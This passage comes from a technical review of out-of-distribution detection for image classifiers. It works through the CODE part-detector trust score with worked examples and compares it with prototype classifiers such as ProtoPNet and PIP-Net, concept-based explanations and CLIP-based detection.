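| Stanford Cars | CUB-200 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 95.4 | 97.0 |

The best evidence for class-based detectors comes from Caltech-101, the mixed collection. When the OOD images were cars, vanilla detectors did worse than chance because they tended to respond more strongly to the cars than to the images they had learned from. Class-based detectors reached 67%, which is still weak, and they had no advantage when the OOD images were birds. On the two collections with a single kind of object, vanilla detectors did better in seven of the eight comparisons, even though a classifier with 200 species needs only four of them, compared with 800 class-based detectors. CODE's use of class-based detectors is sensible for a general-purpose method, but vanilla detectors might work better for a bird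 classifier.

One likely reason is that a class-based detector learns from only about 30 images, while a vanilla detector learns from all 5,994 in the CUB-200 training set. Xu-Darme and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may harm training. With 30 images, the estimate of the mean correlation also has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations. Training and calibration also use the same images. A detector with 2,048 weights can overfit 30 photographs, and new photographs of the species may then correlate less strongly than the recorded mean suggests.

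CODE trains the detectors for each class without using the other classes as negative examples, because different classes can share parts. Cars and buses both have wheels, so penalising a car detector for responding to buses would train it to ignore wheels and respond only to features unique to cars. The classifier has already learned to tell cars from buses, so the detectors only need to check that the usual parts are present. However, a car detector may respond just as strongly to the wheels of a bus, a tractor or a wheelchair, so CODE will probably have trouble with unfamiliar objects that share parts with familiar ones.

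Training takes little compute. In the preprint, Xu-Darme and colleagues ran 30 passes over the training images with the RMSprop optimiser, a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a decay of $10^{-5}$ and a unicity weight of 1. They resized the images but did not otherwise alter them. With six vanilla detectors and bird images of 448 by 448 pixels, a laptop graphics card processed about 1,000 images a minute, so the 30 passes would take roughly three hours. The class-based version adds little computation per image, because each image updates only the detectors of its own class, but it needs more storage. A ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and four detectors per class needs 4,000 vectors, or 8.2 million extra weights.

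### From correlations to a trust score

For a new image, CODE runs the classifier once and keeps both the feature map and the class probabilities. It then computes the score in four steps:

1. For each detector $i$ of each class $c$, find the largest correlation in the feature map, $H_i^{(c)}(x)$.
2. Standardise it: subtract the mean $\mu_i^{(c)}$ that the detector had on training images of its class, and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_i^{(c)}$.
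3. Pass the result through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Average over the $m$ detectors of each class, then average over the classes using the classifier's probabilities $p_c(x)$ as weights.

In symbols:

$$C_i^{(c)}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(H_i^{(c)}(x) - \mu_i^{(c)}\right)/\sigma_i^{(c)}}}, \qquad \text{CODE}(x) = \sum_c p_c(x)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i^{(c)}(x)$$

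The standardisation in step 2 makes detectors comparable. The training losses do not fix the length of a detector's vector, so one detector may have typical correlations around 5 and another around 50. Multiplying a detector's vector by ten multiplies its correlations, their mean and their standard deviation by ten, so the standardised value stays the same.

Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for "sparrow" and 0.1 for "gull", and each class has four detectors. The sparrow detectors have standardised correlations of 0.5, 0, −0.2 and 1, close to their usual level. The gull detectors have −3, −2, −4 and −3, far below their usual level.

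| | Standardised correlations | After the sigmoid | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparrow | 0.5, 0, −0.2, 1 | 0.62, 0.50, 0.45, 0.73 | 0.576 |
| Gull | −3, −2, −4, −3 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.058 |

The score is 0.9 × 0.576 + 0.1 × 0.058 = 0.52.

A second image has the same class probabilities and gull responses, but its sparrow correlations are −2.5, −3, −0.5 and −4. Only the third sparrow pattern is near its usual level. The sparrow average falls to 0.130, and the score is 0.9 × 0.130 + 0.1 × 0.058 = 0.12. MSP is 0.9 for both images, so it doesn't distinguish them. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 on the CODE score would accept the first image and flag the second. An engineer could also look up which sparrow patterns were missing and compare them with reference images from the training set.

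Step 1 keeps the strength of the best match and discards its location. The score would not change if the sparrow's beak appeared where its tail should be, so an object made of familiar parts in the wrong arrangement can be mistaken for in-distribution.

### A typical image scores about 0.5

A detector whose correlation equals its training mean has a standardised value of 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. An ordinary, confidently classified photograph of a sparrow should therefore score somewhere near 0.5. To score close to 1, an image would have to match every pattern far better than the average training image does. The first image above scored 0.52, which is a normal result and does not mean that the image has a 52% chance of being in-distribution (ID). The score is useful for ranking images, and a builder has to choose the threshold from the scores of held-back ID images.

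The sigmoid also limits how much any one pattern can affect the score. With four detectors, an image in which three patterns are at their usual level and the fourth is absent scores 0.375, however low the fourth correlation falls. This helps when a leaf hides part of a bird, because one hidden part lowers the score by at most 0.125, but it makes it harder to detect an unfamiliar object that differs from a known class in one decisive part.

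Because of the calibration, a missing part lowers an image's score less if that part was often hidden in the training images. For example, if a leg detector has a correlation of 10 when legs are visible and 2 when they are not, and 20% of the training images of the species hide the legs, the mean is 8.4 and the standard deviation is 3.2. An image with visible legs then has a standardised value of 0.5 and gets 0.62 from this detector, while an image without them has a standardised value of −2 and gets 0.12. If only 5% of the training images hid the legs, the two results would be 0.56 and 0.01. This matters for real photographs, since legs are not visible in 2,080 images of CUB-200, about 18% of the dataset.

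Xu-Darme and colleagues replaced PARTICUL's normal distribution with a logistic one for speed. The cumulative function of a normal distribution has no simple formula, which slows calculations on large arrays. The cumulative function of a logistic distribution is the sigmoid.

The substitution makes the curve flatter than it should be. The sigmoid formula divides by the scale of a logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.81, times its scale. CODE divides by the standard deviation instead, so its curve belongs to a distribution 1.81 times as wide as the measured one. A correlation two standard deviations below the mean gets 0.12 from CODE, compared with 0.02 from the normal distribution and 0.03 from a logistic distribution with the right width.

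With a single detector, the flatter curve leaves the order of the images unchanged, but the order can change when CODE averages several detectors. Suppose one image is missing one pattern and has standardised values of −3, 0, 0 and 0, while another has every pattern a little weak, with −0.45 for all four. CODE's curve gives them averages of 0.387 and 0.389, so the image with the missing pattern looks slightly more suspicious. A logistic curve of the right width would give 0.376 and 0.307, and the uniformly weak image would look much more suspicious. CODE's flatter curve may be the better choice for a method meant to notice missing parts, but it makes the individual numbers harder to interpret as probabilities.

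### The size of the feature vectors

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as on the angle between them:

$$F_{h,w}(x) \cdot k_i = \lVert F_{h,w}(x)\rVert \, \lVert k_i\rVert \cos\theta$$

The standardisation cancels the length of the detector $k_i$ but not the length of the feature vector. A cell whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the detector therefore has the same correlation as a cell whose vector is perfectly aligned but half as long. This can have a large effect on the score. For a detector with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an image whose correlation equals the mean gets an output of 0.50. If all its feature vectors become 20% shorter but keep their directions, the correlation drops to 8 and the output falls to 0.27, although every part is still in the image.

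This dependence may help CODE. According to *T2FNorm* (2023), ID images generally have longer feature vectors than OOD images in the penultimate layer. The paper's explanation is that ReLU units activate in response to features present in training, so more of them stay at zero for unfamiliar images. If that holds, unfamiliar images will have weaker correlations with all patterns, and vector length is extra evidence of whether an image is OOD. The paper advises against normalising feature vectors when scoring images, since this would make OOD images look more like ID ones.

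The rule has exceptions. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), which uses the size of a feature map as its trust score, also reports that the size is often lower for unknown images, but warns that unrecognisable or deliberately manipulated images can produce strong activations too. ReAct caps activations because unfamiliar photographs can strongly activate a few units. If a pattern detector has large positive weights on those units, its correlation rises with them.

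Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied the question in 44 ImageNet classifiers using the Mahalanobis distance, the basis of MDS. If the features of each class followed a normal distribution, their lengths would cluster tightly around one value. In several strong networks, the lengths varied far more than that, both between and within classes, and the distance mostly followed the length. As a result, images with short vectors looked familiar whether they were ID or OOD. Lengthening the vectors of OOD images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. Scaling every vector to length one before computing the distance consistently reduced errors across the models.

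The finding does not carry over directly to CODE, where short feature vectors have the opposite effect. A plain black image tends to produce small features, which is why the Mahalanobis distance often accepted such images. In CODE, small features give correlations near zero, which will be unusually low if the detector's training mean is well above zero. Because each detector has its own mean and standard deviation, CODE is partly protected against differences in vector length between classes, but not within a class. Two sparrows with equally visible parts can get different scores because one has longer feature vectors, and this variation also inflates the standard deviation that CODE divides by.

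Whether CODE would gain from normalised correlations probably depends on the classifier. Müller and Hein found one vision transformer whose vector lengths roughly matched those expected from a normal distribution, while other transformers of similar accuracy deviated strongly. They also measured one vector per image, taken just before the logits, whereas CODE uses the cells of the feature map before pooling. Running CODE on the same classifier with ordinary and then normalised correlations would be an easy way to find out.

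### Weighting by the class probabilities

The true class of an image is unknown when CODE scores it, so in the preprint Xu-Darme and colleagues used only the detectors of the class that the classifier predicted. They pointed out that the quality of the score therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy. Their bird classifier was right on 83.6% of test images, so for about one image in six, CODE looked for the patterns of the wrong species.

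CODE's weighted average reduces the effect of such mistakes when the classifier is unsure, but does little when it is confidently wrong. Suppose an image shows a gull and the classifier gives "sparrow" 0.9 and "gull" 0.1. If the gull detectors average 0.576 and the sparrow detectors 0.130, the score is 0.17, and CODE will probably flag an ordinary gull. This flag is useful for catching classification errors, but it counts as a false alarm on an OOD benchmark. If the two species have similar heads and wings, however, the sparrow detectors will respond to the gull, and CODE will give the misclassified image a normal score.

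To see what the weighting contributes, Xu-Darme and colleagues also ran CODE with only the top class's detectors. On ImageNet, this lowered the average AUROC for far-OOD datasets from 84.4% to 77.3%, a large drop given that the detectors themselves did not change. The drop has at least two explanations.

The weighted version may do better because it uses more of the right detectors when the top label is wrong, or because the weights bring the classifier's own confidence into the score. In the worked example, the sparrow image has a sparrow average of 0.576 and a gull average of 0.058. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its weighted score is 0.52. If both probabilities were 0.5, the weighted score would fall to 0.32, while a score from the top class alone would stay at 0.576. OOD images often have more evenly spread probabilities, so the weighting lowers their scores even if the top class's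 patterns are present. Part of CODE's performance may therefore come from the same information that MSP uses. The ablation can't separate the two explanations. A comparison with the top-class score multiplied by MSP would help, because this product includes the classifier's confidence but doesn't use any other class's detectors.

The weighting avoids MSP's weakness with similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Because CODE uses no negative examples, the detectors for both breeds can respond to the same ears and muzzle. If the two sets of detectors average 0.58 and 0.55, the score is about 0.56 however the classifier divides the probability between the breeds. Uncertainty between classes lowers the CODE score only when the patterns of the alternative classes are missing from the image.

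### Four detectors or six

Xu-Darme and colleagues found that six detectors per class were not reliably better than four, even though more detectors cover more of the object and averaging over them should reduce noise. In the preprint's class-based results, going from four to six raised the AUROC on three of the six dataset pairs and lowered it on the other three, with changes of 0.1 to 7.2 points. The largest change was a rise from 86.8% to 94.0% for Stanford Cars against Caltech-101, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 3.3 points over three runs, so extra detectors may help on some datasets.

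PARTICUL's classification experiments also suggest that adding more parts soon brings little extra accuracy. Xu-Darme and colleagues used each detector to pick out the features of one part, trained a small classifier on each part and summed the logits. On CUB-200, accuracy was 70.1% with two parts, 79.2% with four, 81.5% with six, and 82.3% with either eight or ten. A network that used the whole image reached 83.3%. Four regions thus contained most of the information needed to identify the species.

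Adding detectors may help CODE so little because the extra ones can be redundant. A fifth detector next to an existing one on the bird's head adds almost no new evidence, but it changes the average. With two of four detectors on the head, the head accounts for half of the class score. With four of six, it accounts for two thirds, and hiding a sparrow's head behind a leaf would lower the score by up to 0.33 instead of 0.25.

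## Showing which patterns were found and which were missing

The word "contextualised" in the title of the CODE paper refers to the training images that accompany the score. Alongside a score of 0.12, for example, CODE can show that the classifier chose "sparrow", that three of the four usual sparrow patterns are missing, and what those patterns look like in ordinary photographs of sparrows. A user couldn't learn what is wrong with the photograph from the score alone, and Xu-Darme and colleagues count this added information among the method's key advantages over other detectors.

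### From detector outputs to a list of patterns

After training, CODE picks a reference image for each detector. From the class's training images, it takes the one whose strongest correlation is closest to the detector's mean. The reference image is therefore a typical example, with a detector output of about 0.5, rather than the best match in the training set.

If a part is often hidden in the training images, this choice can produce a reference image that doesn't show it. The leg detector from the previous section had a correlation of 10 for visible legs and 2 for hidden ones. If 60% of the training images hid the legs, the mean would be 5.2, which is closer to 2 than to 10, so the reference image would show a bird without visible legs. A developer could notice this by looking through the reference images. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest using the visualised patterns to check that the detectors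 have learned distinct and relevant parts.

To mark a pattern in an image, CODE uses SmoothGrad, a method for estimating which pixels affect a number that a network computes. Here the number is the detector's strongest correlation, $H_i$. Its gradient measures how much it would change if each pixel changed slightly. A single gradient can be unstable, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to $n$ copies of the image and averages their gradients:

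$$G_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla H_i(x + \epsilon_j)$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the noise added to copy $j$. The pixels with the largest values form the highlighted region.

For a new image, CODE counts a pattern of the predicted class as present if its detector's output exceeds a threshold, for example 0.3. It then highlights the pattern in the new image and displays a training image for comparison. The table shows the results of applying this threshold to the suspicious sparrow image from the previous section, which had a score of 0.12.

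| Sparrow pattern | Standardised correlation | Detector output | Listed as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0.08 | missing |
| 2 | −3 | 0.05 | missing |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.38 | present |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | missing |

The user would see one highlighted region next to a training photograph. The missing patterns have no region to highlight, so only their reference images can show what normally triggers those detectors.

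An output of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. If the correlations are normally distributed, about 20% of training images fall below this level for each detector. With four independent detectors, about 59% of ordinary images would have at least one pattern listed as missing, but about 3% would have three or more. One missing pattern is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong. A lower threshold of about 0.12 would roughly match the 2% cut-off that PARTICUL used for birds' legs.

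The list covers only the predicted class, whereas the score averages over all classes. Xu-Darme and colleagues believe that listing the patterns of one class is enough to justify a decision and keeps the explanation short enough to understand. This works when the classifier is confident. But the ordinary sparrow from the previous section scores only 0.32 if the classifier splits its probability evenly between "sparrow" and "gull". The list would still show every sparrow pattern as present, so it would not explain the low score. Listing the patterns of every class with a substantial probability would fix this but lengthen the explanation.

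### A motorcycle with car parts

An explanation is particularly useful when the score is wrong. In the preprint, Xu-Darme and colleagues applied four vanilla detectors trained on Stanford Cars to pictures of a car, a bird and a motorcycle. Some of the detectors responded to similar patterns on the car and the motorcycle, which the researchers found visually unsurprising. CODE's class-based detectors could make the same mistake.

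Suppose a motorcycle gets a high score, and the display shows its front wheel next to the wheel of a car. An engineer can see that the detector works as designed and that a wheel isn't enough to identify a car. If the display instead shows two stretches of road side by side, the score could be the same, but the detector has learned the background, and the engineer may want to remove that detector.

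One picture doesn't show how common such errors are. Four vanilla detectors trained on cars still separated cars from Caltech-101 images, including motorbikes, with an AUROC of 97%.

### Did the highlighted region produce the score?

The engineer's diagnosis is sound only if the highlighted pixels caused the high correlation. In a 224 by 224 image, each cell of a 7 by 7 feature map lies over a 32 by 32 pixel square, but the cell's vector may depend on the entire image. Highlighting the square under the strongest cell could therefore miss the pixels that caused the correlation.

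*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two classifiers that compare regions of a new image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes. By default, both enlarge the grid of similarity scores to the size of the image and highlight the area with the highest values. The study compared this method with SmoothGrad and Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the network's layers to the pixels.

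The test deletes the pixels that a method ranks as most important, by colouring them black, and measures how much of the similarity remains at the original location:

$$\tau(a) = \frac{\text{similarity after deleting } a\% \text{ of the image}}{\text{original similarity}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the deleted pixels hardly affected the similarity, and a ratio near 0 means the method found the pixels the similarity depends on. In one example, deleting the 1% of the image selected by SmoothGrad reduced the similarity to 2% of its original value. Deleting only 0.5% selected by PRP had the same effect, while deleting the default region had almost none.

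The researchers averaged the ratio over deletions from 0% to 2% of the image, in steps of 0.1 percentage points. They stopped at 2% because an image with large black areas is itself out-of-distribution, and the network might respond to it unpredictably. A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), added a baseline with randomly chosen importance values. The table gives the average ratios from that version, where lower is better, for regions in test images and classifiers built on a ResNet-50.

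| Classifier and images | Default | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

ProtoTree's default was barely better than random. SmoothGrad was better in every row, but on ProtoTree's birds an average of 82% of the similarity remained. This is partly because the influential region can be larger than 2% of the image. When the researchers deleted up to 10% of the image according to PRP, the similarity to ProtoPNet's prototypes fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% was deleted. For ProtoTree's prototypes, this took about 7%, so even an accurate highlight of 2% would show only part of what the classifier used.

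The choice of visualization method can also make a classifier look biased when it is not. CUB-200 includes outlines of the birds, so the researchers could count the highlighted regions that overlapped the bird by less than 5%. In ProtoTree's test images, 51.9% of the default regions seemed to lie on the background, compared with 14.5% for SmoothGrad and 0.5% for PRP. Because the classifier was the same each time and PRP also did best in the deletion test, most of the apparent attention to branches and sky was probably an error in the visualization. On ProtoPNet's cropped birds, however, PRP did slightly worse than SmoothGrad, with 8.0% of its regions missing the bird compared with 6.1%.

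These percentages don't transfer directly to CODE, which adds its detectors to a frozen classifier and uses dot products instead of distances. But CODE also relies on SmoothGrad, so some of its highlights may well be wrong. A developer could run the same deletion test on CODE's detectors, but should measure the correlation in the original cell, because a second wheel elsewhere in the picture could keep the maximum high even if the highlight was correct. Missing patterns would need a different test, as they have no highlighted pixels to delete. PRP could replace SmoothGrad, but it would need a rule suited to CODE's dot products. In the study, PRP took about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad did with ten noisy copies.

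### Parts that look alike only to the network

Even a correctly located pattern can mislead if the network's measure of similarity differs from the user's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) demonstrated this in two experiments with ProtoPNet on CUB-200.

In the "Head on Stomach" experiment, researchers took a correctly classified bird whose head matched a prototype of a head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the similarity to the prototype at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range, a change too small for people to see. The classifier still gave the right label, but its explanation now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach.

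Hoffmann and colleagues tested this attack on 200 correctly classified images. For each image, they attacked the five most similar prototypes and counted a success if they could move at least one, which is a lenient criterion. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Accidental noise is unlikely to have this effect, so the result matters most where someone may deliberately manipulate the input.

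The other experiment is closer to everyday conditions. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. A ResNet-18 version of ProtoPNet reached 80.2% accuracy on test images with the same pattern of compression, but only 44.8% on the original test images. In their examples, removing the compression also sharply reduced an image's similarity to its best-matching prototype, although the compressed and uncompressed images looked nearly identical. A user who saw one head matched to another would not have guessed that compression contributed so much to the match.

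The repairs that Hoffmann and colleagues tried worked only partly:

- Adversarial training, which exposes the network to deliberately perturbed images, cut the success rate of the attack to 34.0% with the ResNet-18 and 27.0% with the ResNet-34. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.
- Compressing each training image with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, made the similarities more stable. The ResNet-18 then reached 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one. The similarities still changed somewhat with compression.

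Both repairs retrain the classifier, which CODE is meant to avoid. CODE would probably have the same compression problem, because its detectors use the classifier's feature map. If every training image of a species were compressed, the detectors' mean correlations would include the effect of compression. An uncompressed photograph might then get a low score and a list of missing patterns, even though the head and wings are visible. The low score could be a useful warning that the image differs from the training data, but "head missing" would be the wrong explanation.

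### Explaining a detector that doesn't use parts

CODE uses its patterns to calculate its score. Most detectors have no such patterns, so their decisions need a separate explanation afterwards. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) explains an existing detector by learning a set of concepts, which are directions in the feature space. An image's concept score is the dot product of a concept vector with the feature vectors of the image's regions, much like a correlation in CODE.

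To check whether the concepts capture what the detector uses, the method reduces the feature map to its concept scores. A small network then reconstructs the feature map from these scores alone, and the classifier and detector run on the reconstruction. Detection completeness compares the resulting AUROC with the original:

$$\text{detection completeness} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

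where the numerator uses the best AUROC that any such reconstruction can reach. If the original detector has an AUROC of 90% and the reconstruction allows 86%, completeness is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9. A value of 0 means that detection is no better than chance.

Concept separability measures how clearly the concept scores differ between the images the detector accepts and those it flags. With one concept, it is the squared difference between the averages of the two groups, divided by the spread within the groups. With several concepts, the formula is

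$$J_{\text{sep}} = \text{tr}\left(S_w^{-1} S_b\right)$$

where $S_b$ describes the variation between the groups and $S_w$ the variation within them. A set of concepts can be complete without being separable. It might preserve the detector's decisions through small differences in many concepts, which no user could read off a chart.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, using pictures of places as OOD images. An earlier method had learned concepts to explain only the classifier. For the energy score, these concepts had a detection completeness of only 0.67, although their classification completeness, which compares accuracies in the same way, was 0.98. Concepts learned for the detector raised detection completeness to 0.94. Across five detectors, including MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, detection completeness rose from between 0.67 and 0.77 to between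 0.94 and 0.97. So an explanation of why an image got its label may leave out much of why a detector accepted or flagged it.

Concept separability and detection completeness can conflict. For the energy score, adding the separability term to the training objective made the concepts easier to tell apart but lowered detection completeness from 0.97 to 0.94.

The same ratio gives a rough idea of how much CODE's explanation leaves out by listing only one class. On far-OOD datasets for ImageNet, AUROC drops from 84.4% to 77.3% when only the top class is used, so that class retains 27.3 of the 34.4 points above chance, or about 79%. This is only an analogy, because it involves no reconstruction, but it suggests that the list leaves out a noticeable part of what makes the score effective.

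Choi and colleagues rank concepts by their Shapley value, a concept's average contribution to completeness over all the sets of other concepts it could join. For images classified as dolphins, the most important concepts for the energy score included "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea", which the researchers consider intuitive. But the sea is background, so the detector might wrongly flag a dolphin in an indoor pool. In another example, the detector accepted an OOD picture that the classifier had labelled a collie. The picture did contain dog fur, and it scored as high on "furry dog skin" as ordinary collies do. This case resembles the motorcycle with car parts. Unlike CODE, the method also needs an additional set of OOD images to learn the concepts.

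In *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hornauer and Belagiannis compute the OOD score directly from the explanation, which avoids a gap between the two. They build a new detector for a frozen classifier instead of explaining an existing detector. A second network, the decoder, turns the classifier's features and predicted class into a heatmap the size of the image. For an ID training image, the target is an empty heatmap. For an OOD training image, the target is the pixel-by-pixel difference between that image and the ID training image from the predicted class whose features are closest to its own. At test time, the OOD score is the average strength of the heatmap.

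With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the heatmap reached an AUROC of 96.5% and an FPR95 of 15%. The best results among the five baselines were 92.3% and 37%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset of small images, its AUROC was 85.3%, about the same as ReAct's 85.5%, while its FPR95 was 55% compared with 61%. The comparison favours the heatmap because its decoder was trained on OOD images, 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet, while MSP, the energy score and ReAct did not have this advantage.

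The heatmap explains the score in that the score is its average. It is less clear whether the heatmap shows which parts of an object are unfamiliar. Two photographs of the same bird in different positions differ in many pixels, and the training targets treat all such differences as signs of an OOD image. In Hornauer and Belagiannis's examples of landscapes and textures, the heatmaps were bright across the whole picture. A list of patterns with reference images is easier to interpret for a user who wants to know what is missing.

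### Do the explanations help people decide?

None of these experiments measured whether the explanations help people make better decisions. Xu-Darme and colleagues expect a justification to make OOD detection more acceptable to users, but they left a user study to future work. Choi and colleagues call such a study the ultimate test, but say it would be difficult for OOD detectors. A person can guess which features should identify a collie and compare that guess with an explanation, but judging whether an image belongs to the training distribution requires an idea of the whole distribution, which a few example images may not provide.

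A study of CODE could show people a mixture of correctly labelled, mislabelled and OOD images. One group would see only the label and the score, and another would also see the highlighted patterns and reference images. The study should measure how often each group accepts correct labels and rejects the others. Asking people how much they trust the system would not be enough, because a convincing display could also raise their trust in wrong labels. Some images should have misplaced highlights, like ProtoTree's apparent matches on branches, because these might lead people to reject a correct label.

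## Prototype classifiers and component-based detectors

CODE adds part detectors to a classifier that computes its labels without them. A prototype classifier builds the label out of parts from the start: it compares regions of the image with stored parts and adds up the matches. If nothing matches, the lack of evidence should already show in the class scores, and the classifier could decline to answer. Whether it does so depends on how it turns matches into a label. (A prototype here always represents a part. Ke and colleagues use the same word for the average feature vector of a class.)

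### Evidence that never falls to zero

ProtoPNet, from the previous section, stores several prototypes per class as feature vectors. Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, use this formula for the similarity between an image and a prototype $p$:

$$g_p = \max_{z} \; \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $z$ runs over the feature vectors of the image's regions and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A region at a squared distance of 0.1 from the prototype scores about 2.4, one at a distance of 1 scores 0.7, and one at 10 scores 0.1. A final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the products to get the logits. The weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. Training then pushes most of the weights to other classes towards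 zero.

The similarity to ProtoPNet's prototypes gets small for unfamiliar images but never reaches zero. After the softmax, ProtoPNet assigns a class to every image, as ordinary classifiers do.

To give a more useful answer for unfamiliar objects, Hase and colleagues arranged the classes in a tree and gave each branching point its own prototypes. One set separates vehicles from animals and weapons, and another separates ambulances from pickups and sports cars. The network could then classify a forklift, which was absent from its training data, as a "novel vehicle". They trained the network on 15 ImageNet classes and tested it on 15 others from the same broad groups.

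The first task was to put an unfamiliar object in the right broad group. The prototype network did this correctly for 62.2% of images, compared with about 17% for guessing. A VGG-16 network without prototypes reached 62.3%, so the prototypes did not improve accuracy, although they made the decision easier to inspect.

The second task was to detect that an object belonged to a new class. On test sets that were half familiar and half new, a threshold on the top class probability was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Two simple classifiers that Hase and colleagues trained on the logits were right about 75% of the time, but they had the considerable advantage of learning from examples of new classes. The vehicle classifier was trained on three of the four new classes (cab, forklift, tractor and mountain bike) and tested on the fourth. Both classifiers also used the logits rather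 than the similarities to individual prototypes, so their accuracy is little evidence of whether parts help to detect new objects.

The paper's examples suggest why parts alone were not enough. A forklift's wheel was the strongest evidence that it was a vehicle, which is sensible, but a wheel does not help distinguish a forklift from a pickup. The network gave one revolver a 99.2% probability of being an everyday object. A prototype for ambulances had learned to respond to various kinds of lettering, and also responded strongly to pictures of an assault rifle and a wine bottle.

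### A classifier that can score zero

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, changed the arithmetic so that a classifier can find no evidence for any class. PIP-Net first applies a softmax across all prototypes in each region of the image, so each region divides a total of 1 among them. For every prototype $d$, it keeps the largest share found anywhere in the image, called the presence score $p_d$. The score of class $k$ is

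$$o_k = \sum_d p_d\,\omega_{d,k}, \qquad \omega_{d,k} \ge 0$$

At test time, PIP-Net does not apply a softmax over the classes, and it ignores presence scores below 0.1. Suppose the class "Siamese cat" has a weight of 4 for a dark face and 3 for pointed ears. A photograph with presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for these features gets a class score of 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 = 6. A photograph of a lamp with presence scores of 0.02 and 0.05 gets a class score of zero. If the lamp also scores zero for every other class, PIP-Net abstains.

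A class score of zero in PIP-Net is easy to check because each class depends on only a few prototypes. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out that every prototype in a traditional ProtoPNet slightly influences every class. In PIP-Net, more than 99% of the final layer's weights can be zero, and the prototypes with non-zero weights determine the class score exactly. A user can check why "Siamese cat" scored zero by confirming that the image has none of the handful of parts linked to that class.

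Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues' *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (2023) shows how this works for a network trained on 37 breeds of cat and dog. Pictures without animals scored zero for every breed. A water buffalo got low scores because it looked a little like a black dog. When the researchers pasted a second animal into a photograph, PIP-Net gave scores to both breeds. With a softmax over classes, raising one breed's score would have lowered the others. These examples show that the network can abstain, but not how reliably it does.

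PIP-Net's first step still has a weakness because its softmax over prototypes also lacks a "none of these" option, so even an unfamiliar region's scores must sum to 1. PIP-Net abstains if those scores are spread thinly over many prototypes or fall on prototypes that have no weight for any class. But a region far from every prototype can still get a high score for the nearest one, whereas CODE's correlations keep the absolute strength of the match.

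### What it costs to build parts in

Both approaches require someone to build and train the classifier this way. PIP-Net takes 10 passes over the data to learn the prototypes and 60 more to learn the classes, and training changes the whole network. The hierarchical prototype network averaged 82.6% accuracy on familiar classes, compared with 84.9% for the VGG-16 network its training started from. A company with a tested classifier would have to replace it and test the replacement, which CODE avoids.

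*Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (2024) explains an existing network's decisions through concepts and uses prototypes to describe how the network typically uses those concepts for each class. The further a decision deviates from the prototypes, the more likely it is to be an outlier. On ImageNet, CUB-200 and CIFAR-10, this helped to identify OOD images, problems in the data, and decisions based on spurious cues. An unusual pattern of concepts doesn't always mean that the image is OOD, because the network may have learned something it shouldn't have.

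### Comparing images with words

In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) get their parts from a language model instead of from training images. (This is not the Liu who proposed the energy score.) Their method, CoOD, needs no training of its own because it runs on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021.

OpenAI trained CLIP's image network and text network together on pictures and their captions, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. To classify birds, a user writes a short text for each species, such as "a photo of a sparrow", and picks the text whose vector is most similar to the image's. To change the classes, the user only needs a new list of names. CLIP has probably seen pictures of most common objects, so an OOD image here is usually one whose class isn't on the user's list, rather than one unlike anything in CLIP's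 training data.

The simplest detector for CLIP is maximum concept matching (MCM), which is MSP with cosine similarities in place of logits:

$$\text{MCM}(x) = \max_y \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,t_y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\cos(z,\,t_{y'})}}$$

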